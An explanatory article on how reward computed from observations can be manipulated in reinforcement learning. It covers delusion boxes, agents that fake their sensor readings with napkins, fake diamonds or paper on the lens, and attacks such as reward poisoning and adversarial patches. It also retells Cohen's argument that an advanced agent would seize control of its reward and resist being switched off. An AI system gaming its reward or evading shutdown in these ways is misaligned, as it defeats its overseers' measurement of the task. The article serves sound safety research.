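# How reward computed from observations can be manipulated in reinforcement learning

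## How does a state of the world become a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In board games and video games, the reward is easy to supply because the rules already define a score. Most other tasks have no score, so a program, a learned model or a person has to work out the reward from evidence such as camera images, log files or test results. An agent that can change this evidence can raise its reward without doing the task. Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2011, under names including the delusion box problem, wireheading and reward tampering.

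### The textbook picture

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. At each time step, the environment, which is everything outside the agent, is in some state, and the agent chooses an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. For a robot arm that picks up objects, the state might be the latest joint angles, the action a voltage for each motor, and the reward +1 for every object the arm puts in the right place.

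An agent chooses actions using its policy, a mapping from states to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) writes this as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

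A Markov decision process, or MDP, expresses this mathematically. It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

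Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a very small MDP as their running example. It is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. The board holds a diamond, some rocks and a goal area, and the agent pushes a stone by walking into it from the neighbouring square. The reward at each time step is

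reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

While the diamond is in the goal area and the rocks are outside it, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step. If the agent then pushes a rock into the goal area, the reward drops to 0. The reward formula uses the true positions of the diamond and rocks, so the agent can raise the reward only by moving them.

Sutton and Barto put the reward computation outside the agent because, they argue, it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. They also distinguish two roles of reward in an MDP, which are to measure how well a policy performs the task and to provide the feedback from which the policy learns. In a simulator,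 one number can serve both roles. Outside a simulator, the process that produces the feedback is in the same world as the agent, so the agent's actions may affect it.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the MDP to agents that cannot see the whole state. The agent instead receives an observation, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on the state. It must then base its policy on the history of observations and actions, or on a belief state, which can be a probability distribution over possible states of the world.

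The usual partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for imperfect observations but not for unreliable rewards. The reward still depends on the true state and reaches the agent uncorrupted, however poor its observations are. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of ways learning systems can go wrong, points out that in real tasks the agent can confirm the state of the world only through imperfect perception, and designers often have to base the reward on that same perception. In the survey's example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes could get it by closing its eyes.

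### From a wet table to a number

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start from a POMDP without a reward function, because the objective of a real task exists only in the user's intentions, which someone has to turn into numbers. They propose doing this with a reward model, a reward function learned from the user's feedback.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want more rewards to come from measurement. A fitness assistant's reward could combine the user's heart rate, sleep duration and step count. A language tutor's could be based on exam results, and that of an agent working on global warming could be based on carbon dioxide levels. They argue that if a human expert rates actions in advance, without seeing their consequences, the agent can never discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. This is a serious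 argument for measured rewards, but such rewards also make the measuring instruments part of the objective.

According to Lee and colleagues, rewards for training real robots typically come either from people who label each attempt by hand or from complicated reward functions that engineers write by hand and tune by trial and error. More recent work instead uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can, for example, score a video of an attempt from 1 to 5.

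A robot that wipes tables makes a good case to follow in detail. Lew, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Table Wiping via Reinforcement Learning and Whole-body Trajectory Optimization*, trained one in a simulator that tracks every particle of a spill and records whether it is on the table or on the wiper. The obvious reward is the expected share of particles on the wiper. In practice a reward written in pixel values worked better, they report, because the particles' true status is not observable. Each wipe therefore earned a reward computed from the change in pixel values across a 64-by-64 image of the table. (For the related task of gathering crumbs they kept a reward based on the particles' actual positions.)

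All of this training took place in simulation, where the particles determine the image exactly, so no lens or shadow can distort the score for a spill. Suppose instead that the robot keeps learning in a real kitchen, with its score computed from its own camera's images.

The chain begins with the state of the world, which includes every drop of liquid, the table, the lamps, the robot and the camera. The task-relevant feature is how much of the spill is still on the table. The camera, which is the sensor, converts incoming light into an array of colour values. A perception program processes the array and marks the pixels it classifies as spill. Say it marks 400 of the 4,096 pixels before a wipe and 100 after it. The implemented reward function, a few lines of code, subtracts the second count from the first and returns 300. The robot's computer then sends this number to the learning program,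 perhaps through a file or over a network. The learning program updates the policy so that actions that preceded high numbers become more likely.

The update's only information about the table is the number 300 and the robot's record of its images and actions. If the robot had dropped a napkin over the spill, the second count would have been 0 and the number 400, and the update would have favoured dropping napkins rather than wiping. Each of the other links can also be manipulated.

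The distinction between the task-relevant features and the state of the world matters later. If a photograph of a clean table is taped in front of a camera, the camera still works perfectly, since it records whatever is in front of the lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that its relation to the full state of the world has not changed, but the relation between the image and the spill has.

Their notation captures the chain in three lines, given here with words in place of Greek letters. S is the state, O the observation, and R a reward function whose exact behaviour depends on its parameters:

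intended reward = R(S; intended parameters)

observed reward = R(O; implemented parameters)

O = O(S; sensor parameters)

The intended reward is the one the designer would give if they knew the true state. The observed reward is the one the agent or its learning algorithm receives. The implemented parameters are those currently in the reward code. The sensor parameters describe how the task-relevant features show up in the reading, which depends on where the camera points, what covers it, and how the perception program treats its output. R takes a state in the first line and a reading in the second. Because the wiping reward compares two images, O may have to stand for a history of readings. Any difference between the first line and the second is reward corruption. With the napkin on the table, the intended reward is 0 because the spill is still there, but the observed reward is 400.

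Input tampering changes how the reading relates to the task-relevant facts, beyond the range the designer intended. Some variation within that range is harmless. For example, a robot that turns its camera to follow the wiper also changes what the image reveals about the spill. Signal tampering changes the implemented reward function, its output, or the channel that carries the output, for instance by overwriting the 300 in memory. Everitt and colleagues call the first kind RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function) and the second reward function tampering.

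In a misreading, the reading is genuine and the code is unaltered, but the implemented reward function scores the reading wrongly and the agent learns to produce more readings like it. Scoring errors that an agent could exploit in this way are common. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), on learned rewards for robots, reports that models trained on large sets of robot demonstrations incorrectly score scenes that look different but mean the same thing.

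Reward hacking means earning observed reward without doing the intended task, and it includes loopholes that involve no false readings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 2 for cleaning the other two rooms, but the simplified reward used in training is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two. A robot that has to choose between the attic and the other two rooms will clean the attic, which is the worse result for the designer, even if its sensors are flawless.

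### Which variables could an agent have reason to influence?

Covering the spill with a napkin would raise the wiping robot's reward. To find such possibilities before they occur, researchers draw the situation as a causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's actions, diamond utility nodes for what the agent maximises (here, the observed rewards), and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a round or diamond node means that one variable may causally affect the other. An arrow into a square is usually dotted and shows what information the agent has when it decides. The agent chooses a policy for its decisions that maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

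In the basic gridworld, the first action A₁ affects the next state S₂, and S₂ determines the reward R₂. That gives a single path, A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The wiping robot's diagram has two:

A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → sensor parameters → O₂ → R₂

The upper path runs through the spill, and it is the one the designer had in mind. The lower path runs through the camera.

An instrumental goal is something an agent can bring about that in turn raises its reward. Under the path test, influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from an action to a reward. To prove this, we can ask whether the agent could change its expected reward by choosing an action for its effect on X alone, with all its other effects held fixed. It could not if no path leads from the action to X, because the action cannot affect X. It also could not if no path leads from X to a reward, because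 changing X cannot affect any reward.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues) applies the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the opinions lie on a path from the system's choice of posts to its reward. The system may therefore have an incentive to shift them, perhaps with posts that stir up strong emotions. The proposed redesign instead rewards the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts. The user's changed opinions then have no arrow into the reward, so the test rules the incentive out. This guarantee holds only if the model accurately predicts what the original user would have clicked on and does not absorb the effect of earlier posts.

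Everitt and colleagues note that if a variable affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For instance, a robot might switch on a lamp to see the table better.

The test can rule out a goal, but it cannot show that one is present. An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, not that it does. For example, if a reward function gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has no reason to tamper with anything, whatever paths the diagram contains. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone could do better, because for any diagram with a path through X, they can construct numbers that make the incentive real. *Agent Incentives* covers cases with a single decision, which can be the choice of an entire policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the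 same path criteria to a formal definition of what an agent intends.

The diagrams also omit the strength of each path. Two paths lead to the wiping robot's reward, but the diagram doesn't show whether wiping or covering the spill yields more reward, or which the robot would discover first. An incorrect diagram is a more serious problem, because the test treats every missing arrow as a real absence of influence. If the designer overlooks that the robot's arm can reach its own lens, the diagram will lack the arrow from the action to the sensor parameters, and the test will rule out a goal that the robot may well have.

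## Where between the world and the reward can the reading be falsified?

The observed reward can stop reflecting the task at five points between the world and the learning program: in the scene being observed, at the sensor, in the processing and storage of readings, in the scoring of a genuine reading, and in the reward function's own code and output. A designer who wants to account for every route has to examine all five. They differ in how much access an agent or intruder needs to interfere and in how much evidence remains afterwards.

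### From the scene to the reward channel

A robot can falsify the reading by changing the scene in front of the sensor. For example, a hypothetical robot rewarded when its camera shows no spill could cover the spill with a napkin. It needs only its ordinary ability to pick things up. The camera and the code stay intact, so inspecting them would not reveal the manipulation. The evidence is the napkin and the wet patch under it, which will dry.

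An agent can also block or move the sensor, or make it give a false reading, without changing the scene. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination. The car can trigger the bug just by driving in a certain way, and once it finds the bug, it stops driving. The bug changes neither the car's true position nor the code that rewards arrival. A passenger would notice the error at once, and a program could detect it by comparing the GPS position with the distance the wheels had turned.

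In a variant of the same authors' diamond gridworld, the agent and the reward function receive observations of only four squares beside the agent. Each time the agent steps on a certain square, a fake diamond is added to these observations and stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling all four visible squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

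The next link is the software that processes, timestamps and stores the readings. Suppose the wiping robot has reduced the spill to 100 marked pixels. If an old image with 400 marked pixels then replaces the stored "before" image, the robot earns 300 again without wiping. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried out a real attack that altered only timing. Their motivating case is a car that learns to follow a lane, with a reward based on camera and GPS data. An intruder has taken over the car's scheduler, the program that decides when each computation runs. The intruder can read the car's memory but cannot write to it, so it cannot change the value of any reward.

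In experiments by Sarkar and colleagues on two Atari video games, an attacking program delayed rewards by at most eight steps, which paired them with the wrong actions. The agents failed to learn, ending near −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, and near 0 in Breakout. Even randomly reshuffling the rewards caused this. Secure timestamps, which force rewards to arrive in order, hardly helped. Pong scores stayed near −20 because the program could still drop some rewards and shift others. Sarkar and colleagues warn that such an intrusion may go unnoticed for a long time. The experiment borders on signal tampering because the program held back rewards that had already been computed, rather than images.

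In a misreading, nobody alters anything. Leike and colleagues give a real example, again from Atari games, in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the reward model's scores rose while the actual game score collapsed. The agent needed no access beyond playing the game, and it left no trace in the software. The researchers could see the failure only because Atari games keep their own score, and a kitchen has no such score to check against. According to Leike and colleagues, a more accurate reward model can in principle cure a misreading, whereas tampering may call for better protection of the hardware, the software and the feedback.

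The remaining way to falsify the reading is to change the reward function, its output or the channel that carries the output. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes another hypothetical case, in which a house robot discovers that it receives the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor or causes a buffer overflow (a fault in which data spill into neighbouring memory). The robot only has to return to places where rewards were high, which takes no skill at hacking. The case would belong with the GPS fault if the water damaged only an instrument that feeds the reward code, but an overflow that overwrites the code's output is signal tampering.

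An outsider can also attack the same link on purpose. In the experiments of *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), an attacking program listens on the reward channel and, with a set probability, flips the sign of the reward when the agent reaches a goal. Interference this late in the chain is the easiest to check for, because an engineer who still has the original readings can run them through a clean copy of the reward code and compare the results. Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that anyone can feed a reward function arbitrary inputs and look at the output, but the step from the facts to the reading takes a state of the world as its input, which is much harder to supply on demand.

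Security researchers already grade attacks by the attacker's access and by how hard the attack is to notice. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots that run on large pretrained models, uses four levels of access, from none to full knowledge of the system. Its list of robot components runs from perception to outside cloud services but has no separate entry for a reward function, so the table below follows the chain from the spill to the reward.

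| Link | What changes | What stays intact | Access needed | Trace left | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene in front of the sensor | Objects in view | Sensor, software, reward code, channel | Ability to move things into view | The objects, until someone removes them | Napkin over a spill (hypothetical) |
| Sensor | Its aim, its view or its raw output | Task-relevant facts, later software, reward code | Physical reach, a false signal, or a fault that ordinary actions trigger | Damage, an altered view, disagreement with a second instrument | GPS fault that reports arrival (hypothetical) |
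| Processing, timestamps, stored records | The result, timing or stored copy of a reading | Scene, sensor, reward code | Control of the software that handles the data | Changed files or odd timing, sometimes very little | Rewards delayed by up to eight steps (real, on the border with signal tampering) |
| Scoring of a genuine reading (misreading) | Only the agent's behaviour | Every part of the chain | None beyond ordinary actions | None in the machine; an independent measure of the task reveals it | Frozen reward model in Atari games (real) |
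| Reward function, its output or its channel | The code, the number or the message | Scene, sensor, reading | Write access to code, memory or network, or a hardware fault | A clean copy of the code gives a different number | Shower that short-circuits a reward sensor (hypothetical) |

A designer can examine a new system by checking, for each row of the table, who or what has the access listed in the fourth column. If the agent has that access through its ordinary actions, the influence diagram needs an arrow to represent it.

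### Outsiders who change what the policy sees

Either the agent in training or an outsider may be able to falsify the reading. The agent's tampering raises its own reward, whereas an outsider typically wants the agent to fail or to do something the outsider has chosen. Leike and colleagues point out that most research on misleading inputs lets the attacker synthesise any input, but an agent has to create the misleading scene through its own actions.

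Far more experiments exist on outsiders. In the most common kind, the attacker changes the readings that reach a trained policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the standard formal set-up. The environment is in state s, but the attacker shows the agent a different state, ν(s):

action a is drawn from π(a | ν(s)), where ν(s) must lie in B(s)

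next state s′ is drawn from p(s′ | s, a), and the reward is R(s, a, s′)

Here π is the policy and B(s) is the set of false readings the attacker may use in state s. Usually B(s) contains every reading whose values are each within ε of the true ones, where ε is called the attacker's budget. The second line uses s rather than ν(s), so the next state depends on the true state and the reward is correct for what really happened.

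Small changes to an agent's observations can greatly reduce its reward. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent that scored a perfect 21 in Pong. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the agent's score fell to −21. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average reward fell from 3,168 to 734 under the strongest of five attacks. The researchers' defence adds a penalty during training whenever the policy would choose different actions for different readings in B(s), the set of readings the attacker can substitute in state s. With this penalty, the Pong agent kept its 21 under attack, and one defended Hopper agent still earned about 1,403 under its worst attack. A theorem supports the method by showing that the reward lost to the worst possible attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within B(s).

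Recent attacks require less knowledge of the target. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) prepares its attack using only recordings of the task being done safely, without access to the policy's internals. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) alter the physical scene rather than the robot's data, by placing a small sphere in view with a surface pattern optimised by a search program. In simulation, the sphere cut the average success rates of two robot-control models by 31.2% and 39.9%, and in cluttered scenes both models succeeded only about 2% of the time. The attack also worked on a real two-armed robot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a natural-looking patch that is meant to steer the robot towards a particular action whenever the patch is visible, rather than just make it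 fail.

One newer defence tracks every true state that fits the agent's past readings and actions, then picks the action with the best worst-case value over that set. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested the defence's parts separately and found that most of the protection comes from applying this rule while the agent is in use, rather than from training with it. On a small grid, the rule was overly cautious when no attacker was present. The agent must also know ε or an upper limit on it.

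### Outsiders who change the reward

In reward poisoning, the attacker works during training and changes the rewards from which the policy learns. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, consider an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy. After each step the attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward r, and passes a changed reward r̂ to the learner. The total cost of the attack is

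C = sum of |r − r̂| over all steps of all episodes.

An attack counts as efficient if C grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The paper gives an exact test for whether an efficient attack is possible in environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features. The attacker must be able to find changed rewards that make the target action better than every alternative by a positive margin in every state the target policy visits, without changing the reward for the target actions themselves. If such rewards exist, the attacker has to change rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which a competent learner does less and less often. If they do not exist, there is at least one standard learning algorithm that no efficient attack can steer.

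Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. In one, Half-Cheetah, the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards. Among the environments where the test predicted that the attack would work, the learner ended up with the attacker's policy in 97% to 100%, depending on the task. Among those where the test predicted that the attack would fail, it failed in 88% to 93%. The guarantee covers the linear approximations and may not extend to the original tasks.

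Other recent attacks target an earlier point, the human judgements from which a reward model learns. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes one such method, RankPoison, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the case of training on a fixed collection of preferences. These attacks belong in the last row of the table because they change the implemented reward function through its training data.

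### One sensor or two?

Suppose the wiping robot steers by a wrist camera, while a ceiling camera supplies the images for its reward. Someone places a misleading pattern in view of the wrist camera. The robot wipes the wrong spot, the ceiling camera still shows the spill, and the reward is correctly low. If the robot is still learning, the low reward gives it a reason to work around the pattern, though it may not succeed. When Zhang and colleagues simply trained a Hopper agent under attack for half of its steps, it earned only 174 even with no attacker present. Venkatesh and colleagues state as a general rule that an attacker of this kind causes loss only by leading the agent to choose poor actions.

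Suppose the pattern instead hides the spill from the ceiling camera. The robot sees the table clearly but receives a high reward for leaving it wet. The better it learns, the more reliably it repeats the wrong behaviour. The damage also lasts longer. A policy misled only after training works again once someone removes the pattern, but a policy that learned from false rewards keeps the wrong behaviour until someone retrains it.

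If the same camera supplies the robot's observations and the input to its reward function, one false image can corrupt both. For example, if an outsider puts a photograph of a clean table in front of the lens, the robot leaves the real table dirty and doesn't receive the low reward that would have exposed the error. Defences for the policy usually assume that the attack doesn't affect the reward. Venkatesh and colleagues, for instance, compute their training updates from the true state, even while the agent acts on falsified readings.

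Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent that corrupts a shared sensor's reading also loses information it may need later, which somewhat reduces its incentive to tamper. With separate sensors, the agent keeps that information, so the incentive is stronger. How much sharing a sensor helps depends on the task. A robot rewarded for every new spill it removes has to keep finding spills, so it would lose future rewards if it covered its lens. But if it receives a fixed reward for each minute in which the table looks clean, it can cover the lens with a picture of a clean table and keep collecting the reward without seeing the real one.

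A separate sensor can still be the better choice if the agent cannot reach it. A ceiling camera beyond the arm's reach gives the robot a motive to interfere but less opportunity. The robot can still use the napkin, because that works from below. The designer therefore has to weigh what the agent would lose by tampering against what it can physically do, and the better choice can change if the robot later gets a longer arm.

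### Why a fixed budget may not contain a learning agent

Most methods developed to defend against outsiders assume a limit on the attacker. They may not protect against the agent itself, because that limit may not hold for an agent that keeps learning.

Some defences assume a limit on the size of each change. A defence that tolerates a shift of 1/255 in every pixel offers no guarantee against tape on the lens, which changes the covered pixels completely. Venkatesh and colleagues explicitly exclude larger changes to the meaning of an image from their model. A limit on changes to the reward has the same problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider assuming that the observed reward never differs from the true one by more than a small ε, but reject this because all their examples violate it. In their shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum whatever the true reward is.

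Other limits apply to the total amount of corruption over the whole of training. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves a bound on regret, which is the reward a learner loses in comparison with the best possible policy. For linear environments with H steps per episode and d features, the bound after T episodes has roughly this form:

regret ≤ (a term that grows like √T) + C × H × d

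If C, the total corruption, stays fixed, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows. But if an agent finds a trick that distorts its reward by 1 in every episode, C equals T, and the second term adds H × d to the bound for each episode, however long training lasts. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound for the worst case, so a more careful analysis cannot remove this term. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), where C counts corrupted episodes, the bound even contains a term in C².

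An outsider who poisons rewards efficiently needs less corruption as training goes on, because the learner increasingly does what the attacker wants. But an agent that exploits its own reward input corrupts the reward each time it uses its trick, and learning makes it use the trick more often. For example, the gap between the model's score and the game's score widened during training for the Atari agent with the frozen reward model. Further training may also lead an agent to new tricks that a limit on corruption set at the start did not account for.

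There is some evidence that defences can still work when their assumptions fail. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that a learner trained against a weak attacker also held up against a stronger one. That result comes from bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options and its choices do not change the situation, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can walk up to a camera.

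Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues instead assume that the designer has made certain states safe from corruption, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most a known number of the other states are corrupt. The error in each corrupt state can be any size. For the limit on corrupt states to hold throughout training, it has to count those that the agent has not yet learned to reach.

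## Why would an agent falsify what its reward is computed from?

An agent may stumble into a corrupt state. It has a reason to stay there, and to look for similar states, if false readings yield more reward than doing the task. Ring and Orseau (2011) examined when this would be the case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They set aside the practical difficulties of learning and asked what an ideally capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs.

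### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau place a device between the agent and the rest of the world. They call it the delusion box and write it as a function d:

o = d(a, oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is the observation the world produces and o is the observation that reaches the agent. The agent's action a has two parts. One part acts on the world in the usual way, and the other is a program that the box runs on oᵉ. At first this program passes oᵉ through unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any step.

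The agents in this analysis resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. No computer could run it, but Ring and Orseau use it because it is the limit that real agents can only approximate. They compare four versions, which differ in what counts as utility and in how much weight they give the future.

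The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. It can program the box to replace this number with 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to that, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest behaviour. Then, per step,

value of using the box > P(DB) × 1

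value of not using it < P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

The upper line counts only the reward the agent gets if the box exists. The lower line generously assumes that if there is no box, honest behaviour earns the maximum reward. The agent is certain to prefer the box once P(DB) is greater than 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r), which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.5 the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that already gets a reward of 0.9 honestly has less to gain, so its threshold is higher, at about 0.91. Both lines make assumptions unfavorable to the box, so the formula gives an upper bound on the threshold, and the agent may switch sooner. For example, if honest work yields 0.5 with or without a box and a failed attempt to use one yields nothing, the agent switches as soon as P(DB) passes 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the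 argument needs, which is a large assumption for a real robot.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations pass a test for having reached the goal, and this utility halves in value with every step of delay. Suppose the real goal takes ten steps to reach, but two false observations would pass the test. If P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to the delusion box existing, then faking the observations is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻², and pursuing the real goal is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore fakes them once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. This threshold falls as the real task gets longer relative to the fake.

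The prediction-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It keeps mispredicting inputs from the real world, so once it thinks a box is more likely to exist than not, it programs the box to feed it a sequence it can predict perfectly.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, so it gains most from observations it did not expect. It learns nothing new about the world from the output of its own program, which also hides observations it could learn from. Ring and Orseau claim only that the best possible knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the box, which allows occasional use. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

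The agents that do use the box differ in how much they can still observe. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward number and leaves the rest of the observation intact, so it can still see the world. This is signal tampering, because the agent changes the reward after it has been computed. The goal-seeking agent has no such number to overwrite, because a test computes its utility from the observations. It has to replace the observations themselves, so it can no longer see the world. The goal-seeking agent is therefore the better model for a robot whose reward is computed from its own camera's images.

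An agent loses nothing by blinding itself to the world as long as the world cannot hurt it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact, because its reward is already at the maximum and only the loss of its program could lower it. For the goal-seeking agent, the box hides dangers it needs to watch for. Ring and Orseau expect this agent either to find a safe place before using the box or to pursue the goal honestly, unless honest work is more dangerous.

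### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues model the delusion box problem in a more ordinary setting, a POMDP with modifiable reward inputs. The relation between state and observation is fixed in the usual POMDP, but in theirs it depends on sensor parameters that can change at every step and that the agent's actions can influence.

In their gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent steps on the special square (action A₁), and everything after that works as the designer built it. The action changes the sensor parameters, as if the agent had taped a small picture of a diamond to its camera lens. The next observation, O₂, can then show a diamond in the goal area where there is none. The reward function counts the diamonds that O₂ shows in the goal area and computes the reward R₂ from that count.

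Such a path shows only that tampering may be an instrumental goal, so whether the agent has a reason to tamper depends on the numbers. Assume that honest work takes 3 steps and then pays 1 per step, for the one real diamond. Assume that collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area takes 9 steps and then pays 4 per step. In an episode of T steps, where T is at least 9, the totals are

honest work: T − 3

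faking: 4 × (T − 9)

Both earn 8 at T = 11. Faking earns more in every longer episode, with 12 against 9 at 12 steps and 364 against 97 at 100 steps.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the episode never ends, faking earns more reward when 4γ⁹ > γ³, or when the discount factor γ is above about 0.79. Values near 0.99 are common. An agent that plans further ahead therefore has more reason to fake, because making the fakes takes time only once, and they then produce reward for the rest of the episode.

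A learning agent can also find this strategy in stages, with a reward at each stage, which is easier than discovering all nine steps at once. A single fake diamond over the goal area already gives a reward of 1 per step, as much as the real one, and each additional fake increases the reward.

With all four visible squares covered, the agent can no longer see the real board. It doesn't need to, because its reward no longer depends on anything there. (It can clear its view again by adding a fifth fake, which removes them all.)

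### The number on the box or the number in the camera?

The gridworld calculation shows that the agent gets more reward by faking its observations, but the agent still has to discover this. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would do so through deliberate experiment.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* retells the argument for general readers through a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so the designer has no trouble specifying the task. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

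From its past experience, the agent can form two hypotheses: reward equals the number on the box (the distal model), or reward equals the number the camera sees (the proximal model). Both fit the past perfectly, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. They give different predictions for what happens if the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the agent tries this, it receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which refutes the distal model but not the proximal one. More generally, Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal was for the reward itself to be sent, since every observation about the goal has to reach the agent through some physical channel.

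The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Four of them lead to the experiment with the paper. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth what it has to give up to get it. It must not start with a strong bias towards the distal model. It must also be able to run a test without giving up much.

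The remaining two assumptions are that some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent could beat people in a contest that it is possible to win. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would keep using energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, because there is always some small risk left to reduce, and that eventually no energy would remain for people to live on. A simpler trick, such as leaving the paper taped to the lens, would not maximise long-term reward, since someone would notice and switch the agent off.

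The argument depends heavily on the assumption about bias. Cohen accepts that this assumption fails for a program that plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one in which the program is on a planet called Earth, where a computer evaluates its games and could be tampered with. A rational program would not test anything so unlikely. But an agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity to what it already knows. The wiping robot is closer to this case than to the chess program, because it needs some model of its camera to aim its arm.

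A designer might try to train the agent not to use the proximal model by holding false numbers in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen answers that a slightly longer proximal model still fits the data, in which reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Enough training of this kind might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether this could work.

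Cohen does not treat the assumptions as certain. Cohen thinks normal progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that plan in the way the argument requires, but has also designed an agent that does not plan this way. A follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, assigns probabilities to the assumptions and argues that the chance of such a catastrophe is above 35%.

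### Does the agent have to pursue reward?

Everything so far assumes that the agent's goal is reward. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on the website TurnTrout. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). In their usual form, these methods adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

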